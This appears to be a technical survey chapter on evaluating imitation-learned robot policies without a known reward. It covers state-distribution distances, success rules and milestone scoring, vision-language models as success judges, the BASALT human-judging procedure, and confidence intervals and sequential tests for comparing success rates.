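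Swamy and colleagues also give example tasks in which the worst-case loss grows as fast as the bounds allow, in proportion to *T* with trials and to *T*² without them, so a better analysis couldn't remove the gap.

### What the comparison leaves out

Researchers often compare only states, because the actions are missing or hard to compare. The guarantees then cover only rewards that depend on states alone. Suppose two policies move the cup along the same path, but one sends the motors rapidly alternating commands that mostly cancel out. If the reward penalises abrupt commands, as Yu and colleagues' reward did, the policies can reach nearly the same states but earn quite different returns. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation without recorded actions, notes that matching states does not in general ensure behaviour like the expert's.

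Pooling the moments also discards their order. This doesn't affect a return that sums rewards for individual states and actions, but it does affect a success rule that applies to a whole trial. One policy might tilt the cup for one step in every 100-step trial, and another might tilt it for the whole of one trial in every 100. Both have a tilted cup in 1% of their moments, so their pooled distributions can be the same. But if success means never tilting the cup, the first policy always fails and the second succeeds in 99% of trials.

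Order also matters when the recorded state omits what happened earlier. A photograph of a closed coffee machine doesn't show whether anybody has put coffee in it. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) points out that matching individual images fails when the true reward depends on the whole trajectory. Zhu and colleagues describe a partial remedy that allows matches only between moments at roughly the same point in the two recordings.

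### Thirteen thousand simulated agents

The guarantees don't show how well the distance ranks real policies, which may be far from the worst case. Hussenot and colleagues tested this on nine simulated tasks with a known reward, which they used only to check their choices of policy. In five tasks a simulated body had to move along, and in the other four a robotic hand had to turn a pen, move an object, open a door or hammer a nail.

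They trained agents with behaviour cloning, adversarial imitation learning and primal Wasserstein imitation learning (PWIL). Adversarial imitation learning trains a network to tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and rewards the policy for behaviour that the network classifies as the demonstrator's. PWIL rewards the policy for staying close to the demonstrator's states and actions. For each method and task, they trained 500 agents, using 100 combinations of settings and five random seeds, for a total of 13,500. Each agent learned from 11 or 20 demonstrations, and they held out five more.

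They then imitated a developer's choice. They drew 25 of the 100 combinations at random, picked the policy that looked best on some measure, and looked up its true return. They did this 100 times for each measure:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action error | Squared difference from the demonstrator's actions in the recorded states | Worse than state divergence, though some choices reached 75% of the demonstrator's score |
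| State divergence | Wasserstein distance between the states in ten trials and those in the demonstrations | Best for all three methods |
| Novelty score | Error of a network trained to predict another network's random outputs on the demonstrator's states | Good for locomotion, poor for the hand |
| Learned reward | Total reward that the learning method itself gave the policy | Usually worse than action error |
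| Transfer | Return on other tasks, using their known rewards | Better with more tasks, but always behind state divergence |

Using state divergence to choose both the learning method and its settings produced policies that earned about as much reward as the demonstrator, on average, in both groups of tasks. In a separate test, state divergence also ranked policies of widely varying quality better than the other measures did. Using it to pick a checkpoint from during training, instead of always taking the last one, nearly always helped.

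Action error was particularly bad for choosing between methods. It favoured behaviour cloning even where another method had a higher return, probably because behaviour cloning is trained to minimise that error. In adversarial imitation, learned reward scores from different training runs can't be compared, because the network that produces them keeps changing.

Unlike state divergence, the novelty score is low whenever the policy stays in familiar states, even if it reaches only a few of them. An arm that never left its rest position would probably score very well, since every demonstration starts there.

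The study also tested the common practice of choosing settings by the true return. On the hand tasks, this made all three methods look much better than they did with any measure available to a developer who doesn't know the reward. Some of the chosen policies beat the demonstrator, which Hussenot and colleagues attribute to this way of choosing settings. Such a published score can therefore overstate what the method would achieve on a task like the cup.

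The good result for state divergence is partly due to favourable conditions. For the locomotion tasks, the demonstrator was a program trained on the same reward later used to score the policies, so a policy close to it was almost bound to score well. The states were exact lists of positions and speeds, and trials required only computing time. Some tasks remained hard. On the object-moving task, the three methods reached only 73%, 58% and 27% of the demonstrator's score, even with settings chosen by the true return on that task.

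Testing 25 policies ten times each on a real arm takes 250 trials, and a person could usually watch them and count the successes. State divergence is more useful when nobody can easily judge a trial, or when all the candidates still fail and the engineer wants to know which comes closest.

### Camera images and newer tests

Hussenot and colleagues left camera images as an open problem, and suggested using a trained network to turn each image into a short list of numbers before measuring distances. Researchers have since done this often, but mostly to train policies. *ARMADA* (2025), a system in which people help real robots when they get stuck, comes closer to evaluation. It detects failures with an index based on an optimal transport matching between the observations in a trial and those in a demonstration. Detecting a failing trial is easier than ranking 25 policies that all mostly work,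 so this doesn't show whether state divergence computed from images can choose well among policies.

A newer method tries to account for the policy's drift without running it. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, start from the observation that once a policy has made a serious mistake, its predictions for the rest of a held-out demonstration may be irrelevant, because it would no longer be in those states. Their score is calculated as follows:

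1. For each recorded moment, the computer finds similar moments in the held-out demonstrations, using camera images and joint readings, and measures how much the demonstrator's actions vary among them. This sets a tolerance, which is tight for placing an object and loose for moving through open space.
2. The policy's action gets a score of 1 if it is within the tolerance, and a lower score the further it is outside.
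3. The computer multiplies the scores together from the start of the demonstration up to each moment, then averages these running products over the whole demonstration.

An early mistake lowers the final score more than a late one. A policy that scores 0.5 at one step of a 100-step demonstration and 1 at every other step gets a final score of about 0.60 if the mistake comes at step 20 and 0.95 if it comes at step 90.

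Kim and colleagues tested this measure on eight simulated manipulation tasks, with 12 checkpoints from each training run. Its average correlation with success was 0.83, compared with 0.52 for the ordinary held-out loss and −0.22 for squared action error, with lower error counted as better. When they replaced the demonstrations with recordings of successful trials by trained policies, the correlation for the held-out loss fell to −0.10, while the correlation for their measure was 0.79.

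These are good results for a measure that needs no trials. But Kim and colleagues didn't compare this measure with state divergence, and their score only estimates when a policy would leave the demonstrator's path. It doesn't measure where the policy would go next, so a mistake the policy could correct from an unfamiliar state may look the same as one that ends the trial.

### Choosing how to measure distance

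A Wasserstein distance requires a way to measure the distance between any two states, and the choice of measure can change which policy looks better. A robot's state may combine centimetres, degrees and newtons. Hussenot and colleagues rescaled each coordinate to have a standard deviation of 1. This keeps the choice of units from affecting the result, but it gives equal weight to coordinates that may differ greatly in importance.

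Suppose one policy copies the demonstrator's movements exactly but closes its fingers just short of the cup, while another lifts the cup with the elbow raised. If the state has dozens of numbers for the arm and only a few for the cup, the states reached by the policy that misses the cup may well be closer to the demonstrator's. Zhu and colleagues recommend using distances based on the task where possible, which here could mean giving more weight to the cup's height and tilt than to the angle of the elbow.

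Comparing images is harder because dimming the lights changes nearly every pixel, while tipping over a small cup changes few. A trained network can produce a better distance, depending on what it learned to distinguish. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) trained such a network to reflect how a simulated body can move from one state to another. Rewards based on the resulting distance were generally more stable than those based on the original coordinates, and in some tasks they followed the true reward more closely. This evidence comes from individual training runs, and an engineer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't check whether a new network had the same advantage.

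### Too few demonstrations

The engineer has only a sample of the demonstrator's distribution. Suppose the cup can start anywhere along a 20 cm line, and the engineer compares ten trials with five held-out demonstrations. Even a perfect copy of the demonstrator would typically have starting positions about 3 cm away from the recorded ones, just because the cup stood in different places. That gap could easily hide the difference between two good policies. Starting each trial with the cup where it stood in one of the demonstrations would remove much of this noise.

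A distance of zero can also mislead. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) uses a simple inequality, there applied to distributions of actions:

distance(policy, demonstrator) ≤ distance(policy, recordings) + distance(recordings, demonstrator)

A policy that has memorised the recordings perfectly will match the recorded states exactly, but it will still differ from the demonstrator's full distribution of states by as much as the recordings do. Only more recordings can reduce that part of the error.

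Guaranteeing a policy's performance can take a very large number of demonstrations. With five features, γ = 0.99 and 95% confidence, Abbeel and Ng's formula for their training method gives about 21,000 demonstrations as enough to ensure that the policy's return is within 5 of the demonstrator's. The formula covers the worst case, so far fewer may be enough in practice, but a laboratory with 100 or 200 demonstrations can't rely on it for a guarantee.

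### Good policies that behave differently

Like a high held-out loss, a large distance doesn't prove that a policy is bad. A policy that lifts the cup twice as fast as the demonstrator will have a large distance even if it never spills.

Demonstrators also differ from one another. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) calls the usual assumption of a single ideal expert unrealistic, because people use different strategies and vary slightly even when they use the same one. In the earlier example, half the demonstrators pass a bottle on the left, at −1, and half on the right, at +1. A policy that always passes on the left has a Wasserstein distance of 1, because half its moments must move 2 units. A policy that drives into the bottle, at 0, also has a distance of 1, because all its moments must move 1 unit. Total variation would distinguish the two policies, giving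 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second, but only if the engineer had grouped the positions sensibly.

If the demonstrators are flawed, a policy can look worse for improving on them. Suppose they spill coffee in 30% of their recordings. A policy that spills just as often has a distance of zero, while one that never spills has a larger distance. Zhu and colleagues describe partial matching, which leaves out a chosen share of the moments, as a way to handle flawed data. If the computer matches only the best 70%, the policy that never spills also gets a distance of zero. But so does a policy that lifts the cup cleanly in 70% of trials and throws it on the floor in the rest, because partial matching can leave out the policy's failures as well as the demonstrators'. The engineer could leave out only moments from the demonstrations and require a match for every moment from the policy. The policy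 that throws the cup would then have a distance above zero, but distinguishing the policy that never spills from the one that spills as often as the demonstrators would still require someone to decide that spilling is a failure.

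## Task success: defining it and judging it

An engineer can decide that spilling is a failure without writing a whole reward function. A success rule is a stated condition that a trial must meet to count as a success, and the success rate is the share of trials that meet it. Most of the robot studies described so far judged their policies this way, including the ones that tested held-out loss. The hard parts are choosing the rule and finding out whether a trial met it.

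### Turning "grasps the cup" into a rule

"The robot grasps the cup" is too vague to score. If the arm misses the cup, tries again, lifts it and drops it a moment later, some people would call that a success and others wouldn't. A more precise rule could be:

> A mug of coffee, filled to 2 cm below the rim, stands anywhere in a marked area of 30 by 20 cm. Within 30 seconds, the arm must raise the mug by at least 20 cm and hold it there for 3 seconds, without spilling. It may try again after a missed grasp, but the trial fails if anybody touches the arm or the mug.

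Changing any of these details can change the success rate. The starting positions matter a lot. One of the simulated chess policies that Kripner and Straka trained succeeded in 30% of trials when the king started up to 8 mm off the centre of its square. It succeeded in 50% of trials on an easier set of moves where the king started in the centre. Starting positions can also make a useless policy look good. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a benchmark that recreates real robot scenes in simulation, describes a policy that only lowered its arm slowly onto the workbench. The target object happened to be in the arm's path, so the policy scored higher than others that moved more but failed.

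Requiring the success condition to hold for a set time excludes trials that meet it only momentarily. *GCIMOPT* (Goikoetxea and Palacián, 2026) defines success for simulated machines as a binary function of the state. For example, a drone moving in two dimensions must be within 5 cm of its goal, nearly still and nearly level. The trial succeeds if the drone meets these conditions at any moment in the allowed time, even if it doesn't stay there. A similar rule for the cup, using only height and speed, would count a cup that the arm had thrown into the air, because it is briefly still at the top of its path. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) uses results from real robots that had to place a named object "stably" in or on a receptacle within 900 steps. "Stably" excludes a thrown object, but without a stated holding time, the scorer has to decide how long the object must stay in place.

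The time limit can determine which policy has the higher success rate. In the earlier example, a hasty policy lifts the cup at step 50 in 60% of trials, while a careful one always lifts it, but only at step 200. Their success rates are 60% and 0% with a limit of 100 steps, but 60% and 100% with a limit of 300.

Retries raise the success rate too. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success and doesn't affect the next, a policy allowed two attempts succeeds 84% of the time. Counting the second attempt is reasonable if the robot would get one in actual use, but not if the evaluator reruns failed trials without reporting it. Kripner and Straka never discarded a failed trial, and repeated one only if somebody had set it up wrongly, for example by putting the king on the wrong square. Evaluators need a similar rule for human help. If a person pushes the cup back within reach and the arm then lifts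 it, the person is partly responsible for the success.

### Policies A and B under two rules

Counting a spill as a failure reverses the ranking of the two policies from earlier. Policy A always lifts the cup but spills in 40% of trials, and Policy B never spills but fails to lift the cup in 20%.

| Success rule | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| The arm lifts the cup | 100% | 80% |
| The arm lifts the cup without a spill | 60% | 80% |

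Which rule is right depends on how much a spill matters where the arm will work.

An engineer who isn't sure which definition of success to use can report the rate under each. Kripner and Straka do this for the placement of a chess king. A move succeeds if the king is left standing with its centre inside the target square, and it is a "strict success" if the whole base is inside. The base is 20 mm wide and the square 31 mm, so the king can be up to 15.5 mm off centre in each direction under the ordinary rule, but only 5.5 mm under the strict one. Reporting how often each outcome occurred, such as 60% clean lifts and 40% spills, is even better, because readers can then apply whichever rule suits them.

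### Is a success rule a reward function?

One could object that anybody who can write a success rule has a reward function, so the reward was never unknown. Formally, a success rule is indeed a reward function. Suppose the policy gets a reward of 1 once, at the end of a successful trial, and 0 otherwise. With no discount, the return of each trial is then 1 or 0, so:

J(π) = 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure) = P(success)

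Under this reward, the undiscounted expected return equals the success rate. Adding a discount makes the two differ, because early successes then count for more than late ones. The state has to include everything the rule depends on, such as a timer for the 3 seconds of holding and a record of whether any coffee has spilled.

However, this is rarely the reward that people actually care about, because it treats all successes as equally good and all failures as equally bad. Let *p* be a policy's success rate, V₁ the average true return of its successful trials, and V₀ that of its failed trials. Then:

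J(π) = p × V₁ + (1 − p) × V₀

The success rate ranks policies correctly if V₁ and V₀ are each the same for every policy and V₁ is greater than V₀. For A and B, V₀ differs. Under the rule "lifted without a spill", all of A's failures are spills, which score 0.8 under Reward 1, and all of B's are failed lifts, which score 0. A's return is therefore 0.92 and B's is 0.80, although B has the higher success rate.

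The success rate is guaranteed to be close to the expected return if the rule leaves out only minor things. Suppose the true return is between 1 − δ and 1 for every success, and between 0 and δ for every failure. Each trial's score of 1 or 0 is then within δ of its true return, so the success rate is within δ of the expected return. With δ = 0.05, a policy whose true success rate is more than 10 percentage points higher than another's must also have the higher expected return. But if the rule counts a spill as a failure when it is really worth 0.8, δ is at least 0.8, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

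The objection is correct but has limited force, because a success rule is only a coarse and partial reward, applied at the end of a trial. An engineer can write one without weighing delays against spills, and a person can check it without being able to score every step. But the rule covers only what it mentions. Under the rule above, an arm that nearly crushed the mug, or swung it past somebody's face, would still succeed. The reward function that would account for such behavior is still unknown.

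An engineer could also train on a success rule that a computer can check, but a rule that works for evaluation may not help much with training. Kripner and Straka ran a chess policy for 1,000 simulated trials, labelled each trial as a success or a failure, and trained a new policy on the labelled trials and the original demonstrations. The new policy succeeded 29.8% of the time, compared with 29.9% for a policy trained for equally long on the demonstrations alone.

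### Scoring more than success and failure

Success rates are uninformative when every policy fails. Kripner and Straka therefore graded each trial on the real arm by the furthest milestone it reached:

| Score | Milestone | What the person grading has to see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No contact | The gripper missed the king completely |
| 1 | Contact | At least one jaw made contact with the king |
| 2 | Grip | Both jaws pressed against the king from opposite sides |
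| 3 | Lift | The arm raised the gripped king about 1.5 cm off the board |
| 4 | Carry | The arm brought the middle of the king over the target square |
| 5 | Success | The arm has let go of the king, which stays upright with its centre in the target square |
| 6 | Strict success | In addition, no part of the base extends beyond the square |

One policy, trained on 32 demonstrations, succeeded in none of its 25 trials. Another, trained for longer on 128 demonstrations, succeeded in two. That difference could easily be luck, but the second policy had clearly learned more. It touched the king in 15 trials and gripped it in 8, while the first touched it in only 6 and never gripped it. These milestones also show where a policy fails. A policy that had trained in simulation before learning from 256 real demonstrations gripped the king in 23 trials but succeeded in only 14, so most of its failures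 came after the grip.

Average scores can rank policies wrongly because the steps between milestones aren't equally valuable. A policy that always carried the king to the target and then knocked it over would average 4, while a more useful policy that achieved strict success in 60% of trials and never touched the king in the rest would average 3.6. Kripner and Straka avoid this problem by reporting the share of trials that reached each milestone.

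Other scoring sheets distinguish kinds of failure, and *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes several. In RH20T, a large collection of robot recordings, the operator gives 0 for a robot fault, 1 for an attempt that finished but missed its goal, and 2 to 9 for successes of different quality. This stops a broken motor from counting against the policy. ArmnetBench, which tests policies on low-cost arms, has a "suboptimal" category between success and failure. Recording which trials ran out of time is also useful. Navasardyan and colleagues sampled 67 failures from a test in which an arm moved items between bins, and 61 of them were timeouts. Some of those trials might have succeeded with a longer limit, while a trial in which the arm dropped an item probably wouldn't have.

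A score for speed or effort can separate policies that succeed equally often. For each successful trial, Goikoetxea and Palacián compare the policy's cost *J*, which here is a quantity to minimise, with the lowest cost J* that an optimisation program found for the same start and goal:

excess cost = 100 × (J − J*) / J*

This requires a written cost function, which the cup task doesn't have, but an engineer could measure the time taken instead. Either way, the score covers only successful trials, so it can favour a policy that succeeds only when the task is easy. Suppose one policy lifts nearby cups in 5 seconds and never reaches distant ones, while another lifts nearby cups in 5 seconds and distant ones in 15. If half the cups are distant, the first policy averages 5 seconds and the second averages 10, even though the second is better. Comparing them only on the trials where both succeeded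 would fix this.

None of the chess milestones covers damage, so an arm that scratched the board could still score 6. For a robot that works near people, it makes sense to count safety violations separately, with a stated condition for each, such as touching a person or exceeding a certain force. If the engineer subtracted points for violations instead, a policy that burned someone's hand could offset the penalty with enough clean lifts.

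### Sensors, simulators and people as judges

A sensor is an easy way to judge success if it measures what the rule depends on. Joint angles can show how high the gripper is, and scales under the table could detect spilled coffee. But a sensor's reading is often only loosely related to success. The plastic parts of the chess arm bend by up to 2 cm under load, so joint angles alone would be a poor way to tell which 31 mm square the king was on. Joint angles would also give the same height whether the gripper held the cup or nothing.

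A simulator knows the exact position of every object and can apply a rule to thousands of trials without mistakes. The results still depend on the rule, as with the simulated policy that moved the dish rack instead of the plate. They also depend on what the simulator models. For example, if it treats coffee as a solid block inside the cup, it will never record a spill.

People can judge outcomes that no available sensor can measure, and they usually know what the instruction meant. But they are slow. They may also favour a policy they hope will do well, so it helps if they don't know which policy they are watching. They also make mistakes. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the recordings in their benchmark and replaced those whose original labels seemed wrong or ambiguous.

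### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images and text as input, so an engineer can give it the instruction and a recording of the trial and ask whether the robot succeeded. Navasardyan and colleagues note that researchers typically treat the answers as correct. To test that assumption, they compared the answers of 13 models with the existing labels of 2,197 recorded attempts. *OSCAR* (2026), which presents a system that generates videos of robot trials, also checks the model that scores those videos. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a model specifically to detect success.

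Several results below are balanced accuracies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of real successes and the percentage of real failures that the judge identifies correctly. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | Recordings | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the 13 that Navasardyan and colleagues tested | 2,197 attempts from 14 sources | 77% balanced accuracy |
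| GPT-4o, in the same test | The same attempts | 69% balanced accuracy |
| The model in *OSCAR* | 100 real attempts, half of them successes | 78%; it recognised 66% of successes and 90% of failures |
| The model from Chen | 268 attempts by the type of robot it was tested for | 95.2% balanced accuracy |

Ordinary accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. The published accuracy of RoboFAC-7B, a model built to detect robot failures, is 80.6%, but about 80% of the recordings in that test were failures. On a balanced set of 60 recordings, it labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its balanced accuracy was 53%, about the same as guessing.

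A judge that does well on one robot may do worse on another. Navasardyan and colleagues cite a 2025 project in which GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 89% on one collection of recordings, 20 points higher than its average in their own test. Chen's model was excellent on recordings of one type of robot arm, but on recordings from new laboratories and robots it had a 0.890 chance of rating a random success above a random failure, slightly below the 0.900 of the general-purpose model he started from. Navasardyan and colleagues also compared five specialised detectors with their original models, and all five did worse, although two did so by a negligible amount.

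The models are most reliable when they only need to detect which object moved, and least reliable when the result depends on contact. No model had a balanced accuracy above 60% on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole. In one failed grasp, a camera angle made some grapes look as if they were between the robot's fingers. The model also received two views that showed the grapes still on the table, but it classified the grasp as successful. A model would probably detect whether the arm had lifted the cup, but could easily miss a few drops of coffee on a dark table.

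Cropping the video to the part that matters helped a little. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose the region to crop and then judge the cropped video, which raised its balanced accuracy by 2.3 points. Cropping corrected 223 judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote among the three best models helped about as much.

These figures don't measure only the models' mistakes, because some of the labels in *FailBench* came from simulators or from the way a failure was constructed, and others may be wrong. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so newer models may well do better.

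### How a judge's mistakes change the success rate

A judge that makes mistakes reports a success rate of:

reported rate = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Here *p* is the true success rate, recall is the share of successes the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of failures it recognises. With a recall of 0.66 and a specificity of 0.90, as in *OSCAR*, policies with true rates of 80% and 60% would appear to succeed about 55% and 44% of the time. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 11. An engineer who knows the two error rates can reverse the formula to recover *p*:

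p = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same for every policy, which is doubtful when policies fail in different ways. Suppose success means lifting the cup without a spill, and the judge's only mistake is missing some spills. Policy B never spills, so its reported success rate is correct at 80%. Policy A always lifts the cup but spills in 40% of trials, so its reported rate is 60% plus 40% times the share of spills missed. If the judge misses more than half of the spills, A scores higher than B, as it would under a rule that ignored spills.

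It is hard to predict whether a judge will more often miss successes or call failures successes. The model in *OSCAR* missed a third of the successes but rarely called a failure a success. Navasardyan and colleagues found the opposite tendency when they read the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the strongest model whose reasoning they could see. It often wrote that something was unclear and then answered "success" anyway. They read only a small share of its errors, without a fixed procedure, so this is weak evidence about other models. The safest approach is to have people label some trials of each policy being compared and measure the judge's errors on those.

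### Tasks that have no clear rule: BASALT

For some tasks, even a success rule is hard to write. In the BASALT competitions, programs had to complete four tasks in the video game Minecraft: finding a cave, building a beautiful waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it, penning farm animals beside a village house, and building a new house in the style of the village. Contestants got an English description of each task and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function.

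A program can check some things about these tasks, but not very well. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which presents a dataset of human demonstrations from the 2022 competition, counts an attempt as a success if the player deliberately ended the game instead of dying or running out of time. By this rule, a player who quit after less than two seconds, probably by a misclick, succeeded at finding a cave. In 67 other recordings, the player found a cave but kept exploring. Such cases are rare among the more than 13,000 recordings, but a policy that learned to quit immediately would have a perfect success rate.

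The organisers therefore asked people to judge. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the procedure:

1. They ran every program in the same set of Minecraft worlds and recorded videos.
2. A judge watched videos of two programs attempting the same task in the same world, and decided which had done better.
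3. TrueSkill, a rating system for games, turned thousands of these decisions into a score for each program on each task, along with an estimate of how uncertain the score was.
4. The organisers rescaled the scores so that no single task would dominate, and averaged them over the four tasks.

The rescaling in the last step was:

rescaled score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here *x* is a program's score on a task, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the programs' scores on it. When every program performs about equally badly, the minimum of 1 prevents division by a tiny σ from turning small, random differences into large ones.

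In 2021, the top three programs scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55. The organisers' policy, trained by behaviour cloning, scored −0.21. All the programs did about equally badly at building a house. Shah and colleagues think repeating the evaluation might well have put the top three in a different order. A public leaderboard that ran during the competition ranked the programs completely differently, but it had too few comparisons to be reliable.

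The scores are also relative to the group, so a program could improve its score just by facing weaker opponents. For the 2022 competition, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, added two expert human players and a program that acted at random, which makes the scores easier to interpret:

| Task | Human experts | Best program | Behaviour cloning | Random actions | Comparisons judged a draw |
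|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 2.52 and 1.94 | 0.56 | −0.43 | −1.80 | 28% |
| Make a waterfall | 2.42 and 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.23 | −1.29 | 31% |
| Pen animals | 2.46 and 2.52 | 0.28 | −0.19 | −1.14 | 44% |
| Build a house | 2.34 and 2.28 | 1.11 | −0.42 | −1.16 | 44% |

The people were far better than every program at every task. The policy trained on their demonstrations by behaviour cloning was better than random actions.

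The judges in 2022 were 65 online workers who had passed a short test on Minecraft. They had to explain each choice, which helped the organisers identify careless answers. The organisers rejected 417 answers, about 12% of the total, and kept 3,049. This kind of evaluation is expensive. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the proposal for the first competition, estimated that it would cost about $100 per submission. The 2022 answers cost $14,849, or nearly $5 for each one kept.

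Draws were common, especially for the two harder tasks, where Milani and colleagues think the programs were hard to tell apart. They put the 2021 draw rate at 80% and note that the change of judges may explain some of the drop. A draw means one judge saw no clear difference, so the draw rate doesn't measure disagreement between judges. To measure that, the organisers would have to show several people the same pair of videos and count how often their answers differed.

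The judges also answered more specific questions, such as which player had harmed the village less or seemed more human. Their answers revealed problems that a success rate would have missed. The winning program of 2022 created waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players', but it was much worse at choosing a location and taking a good picture. The answers about harm need care, because a program can avoid harming the village by achieving nothing. Milani and colleagues suggest using the random program to check the judges' answers, since it should score poorly on everything except avoiding harm.

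Even careful judges can rank policies wrongly when they compare single trials, because the comparisons don't show how much better one trial is than the other. Suppose judges who agree with Reward 1, which ranks a spill above a failed lift, compare random trials of Policies A and B. They prefer B's trial when B lifts cleanly (80% of its trials) and A spills (40% of its trials), which happens in 32% of pairs. They prefer A's trial whenever B fails to lift, which happens in 20% of pairs. The remaining 48% are ties between two clean lifts. B therefore wins more often, although A has the higher expected return under Reward 1.

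## Estimating a success rate from few trials

Suppose one policy for the cup task succeeds in 7 of 10 trials and another in 9 of 10. The second may not be better, because the cup slips differently each time and either policy could easily get a different count tomorrow. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured how much such counts vary, using the same arm, ball-and-basket task and four types of policy as his work on held-out loss. The study covers 1,340 trials over 17 days. In twelve retests, each of an unchanged policy on the same ten arrangements of the balls, the number of successes changed by 2 on average, as much as the difference between 7 and 9.

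### The Wilson interval

Each policy has a true success rate *p*, which is the share of trials it would pass if the engineer could go on testing it forever under the same conditions. If the trials are independent, the share of successes in *n* trials, written p̂, varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The Wilson interval contains every value of *p* that lies within a chosen number of these standard deviations, *z*, of the observed share:

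|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval

Solving for *p* gives the two ends of the interval:

p = [p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 7 successes in 10 trials, the middle of the interval is (0.7 + 0.192)/1.384 = 0.644. The distance from the middle to each end is 1.96 × √(0.021 + 0.0096)/1.384 = 0.248, so the interval runs from about 40% to 89%.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
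|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |

About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. Running five times as many trials makes them roughly half as wide.

A simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is unreliable for success rates near 0% and 100%. For a policy that succeeds in all ten trials, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. Raising the lower end of the Wilson interval to 99% takes about 380 trials without a failure.

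To compare two policies, the engineer needs an interval for the difference between their success rates. Cowling uses a method by Newcombe that combines the two Wilson intervals. For 9 and 7 successes out of 10, the interval runs from −16 to +51 percentage points, so the policy with 7 could still be the better one. For 45 and 35 out of 50, it runs from +4 to +35. The table's separate intervals for that second pair overlap slightly, so overlap alone doesn't show that a difference could be due to chance.

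Cowling calculates that two batches of ten trials must differ by about six successes, such as 2 against 8, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Even 40 trials per policy did not settle one of his main questions. With 100 demonstrations, ACT succeeded in 37 of 40 trials and π0.5 in 30 of 40, but a gap at least that large would arise about 7% of the time if the two policies were equally good.

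### Paired starts and blind grading

Testing both policies from the same starting positions can make a comparison more precise. Suppose the policies with 35 and 45 successes faced the same 50 positions. The exact McNemar test, which Cowling uses for such pairs, counts only the positions where one policy succeeded and the other failed, since the rest don't help to tell them apart. If the better policy succeeded everywhere the other did, there are ten such positions, and it succeeded at all of them. Equally good policies would produce a result at least this one-sided with probability 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.002. If the two never failed at the same position, the better one succeeded at 15 of the 20 positions that count, and the probability is about 0.04. A test that ignored the pairing would give about 0.02 in both cases.

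Pairing therefore adds precision only if the starting position strongly affects the outcome. In Cowling's re-tests, 40 of 120 outcomes changed, compared with about 44 expected if the arrangement of the balls had no effect. Pairing would have added little precision to his comparisons, but it still ensures that neither policy gets the easier positions. If the engineer also alternates between the policies, changes in the light or wear on the gripper should affect both about equally.

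Blind grading means that the person running the trials doesn't know which policy is in control. Without it, the operator's expectations can affect how a trial is run as well as how it is scored. An operator who expects a policy to fail might set the cup down less carefully or stop a trial sooner. Blinding is easy to arrange if a computer assigns the policies under code names. Cowling worked alone and knew which policy he was testing, so he later checked his scores against the joint and camera recordings. The recordings contradicted 27 of the 1,340 scores, and correcting these reduced the number of successes from 473 to 463. Such a check can find wrong scores, but it can't detect a habit of placing the balls more favourably for one policy.

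### Stopping early without more false findings

If one policy succeeds in 7 of ten trials and another in 9, running more trials and repeating an ordinary statistical test raises the risk of a false finding. Suppose a single test has a 5% chance of finding a difference between equally good policies. If an engineer tests five times, at evenly spaced points as a large sample is collected, and stops at the first positive result, that chance rises to about 14%.

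Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a test called STEP that lets the engineer check after every trial. It works as follows:

1. The engineer chooses an acceptable probability of a false finding, α, and the largest number of trials they could run for each policy, *N*.
2. Before the trials start, a computer goes through every pair of success counts that could occur after one trial each, two trials each, and so on. It marks as many of them as possible as grounds for declaring a winner, while keeping the risk within a budget that grows with each trial.
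3. After each pair of trials, the engineer looks up the two counts and either stops or continues. If there is no winner after *N* trials each, the test gives no verdict.

The budget in step 2 is:

probability of a false finding by trial n ≤ α × n/N

This has to hold for any success rate that two equally good policies might share. With α = 5% and N = 50, each pair of trials can add 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

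Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to trials they had already run, to see when it would have stopped:

| Task | Success rates compared | Maximum trials per policy | Trials per policy when STEP stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel, real robot | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Clean up a spill, real robot | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Put a carrot on a plate, real robot | 68% and 76% | 100 | No verdict |
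| Put a spoon on a towel, simulated | 8% and 39% | 500 | 36 |
| Put an aubergine in a basket, simulated | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stack cubes, simulated | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The spill comparison was between familiar and unfamiliar objects with the same policy. In the others, two policies faced the same task.

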